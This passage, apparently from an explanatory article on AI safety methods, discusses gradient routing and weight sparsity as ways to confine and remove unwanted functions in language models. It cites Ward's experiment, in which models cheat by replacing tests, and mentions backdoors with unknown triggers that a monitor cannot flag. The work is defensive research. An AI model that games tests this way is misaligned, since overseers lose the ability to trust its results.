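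The unrouted model had the same spare neurons, and the same group was removed, but gradient descent had not concentrated the cheating there because nothing in the loss distinguished the two groups. Some other division of the network might have separated the cheating better, but the experiment didn't include a search for one. Still, the result shows that a developer can't add spare neurons and expect ordinary training to move an unwanted function into them.

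In 2023, defenders of the argument against hidden functions stressed that gradient descent changes every weight that could help reduce the loss. This makes it harder to get clean boundaries between a network's parts. Gradient routing gets a cleaner boundary by preventing some of those changes.

Gradient routing requires little extra compute, but a developer has to know roughly what to look for. Absorption relaxes this requirement somewhat. In Ward's experiment, routing the replaced tests was enough to keep the undetected kinds of cheating from growing, and in six smaller environments, detecting some forms of cheating was enough to suppress others. But the monitor would have nothing to flag if a backdoor's trigger were unknown. Weight sparsity doesn't require developers to recognise the function in advance, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute, so they are unlikely to use it for their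 most capable models.
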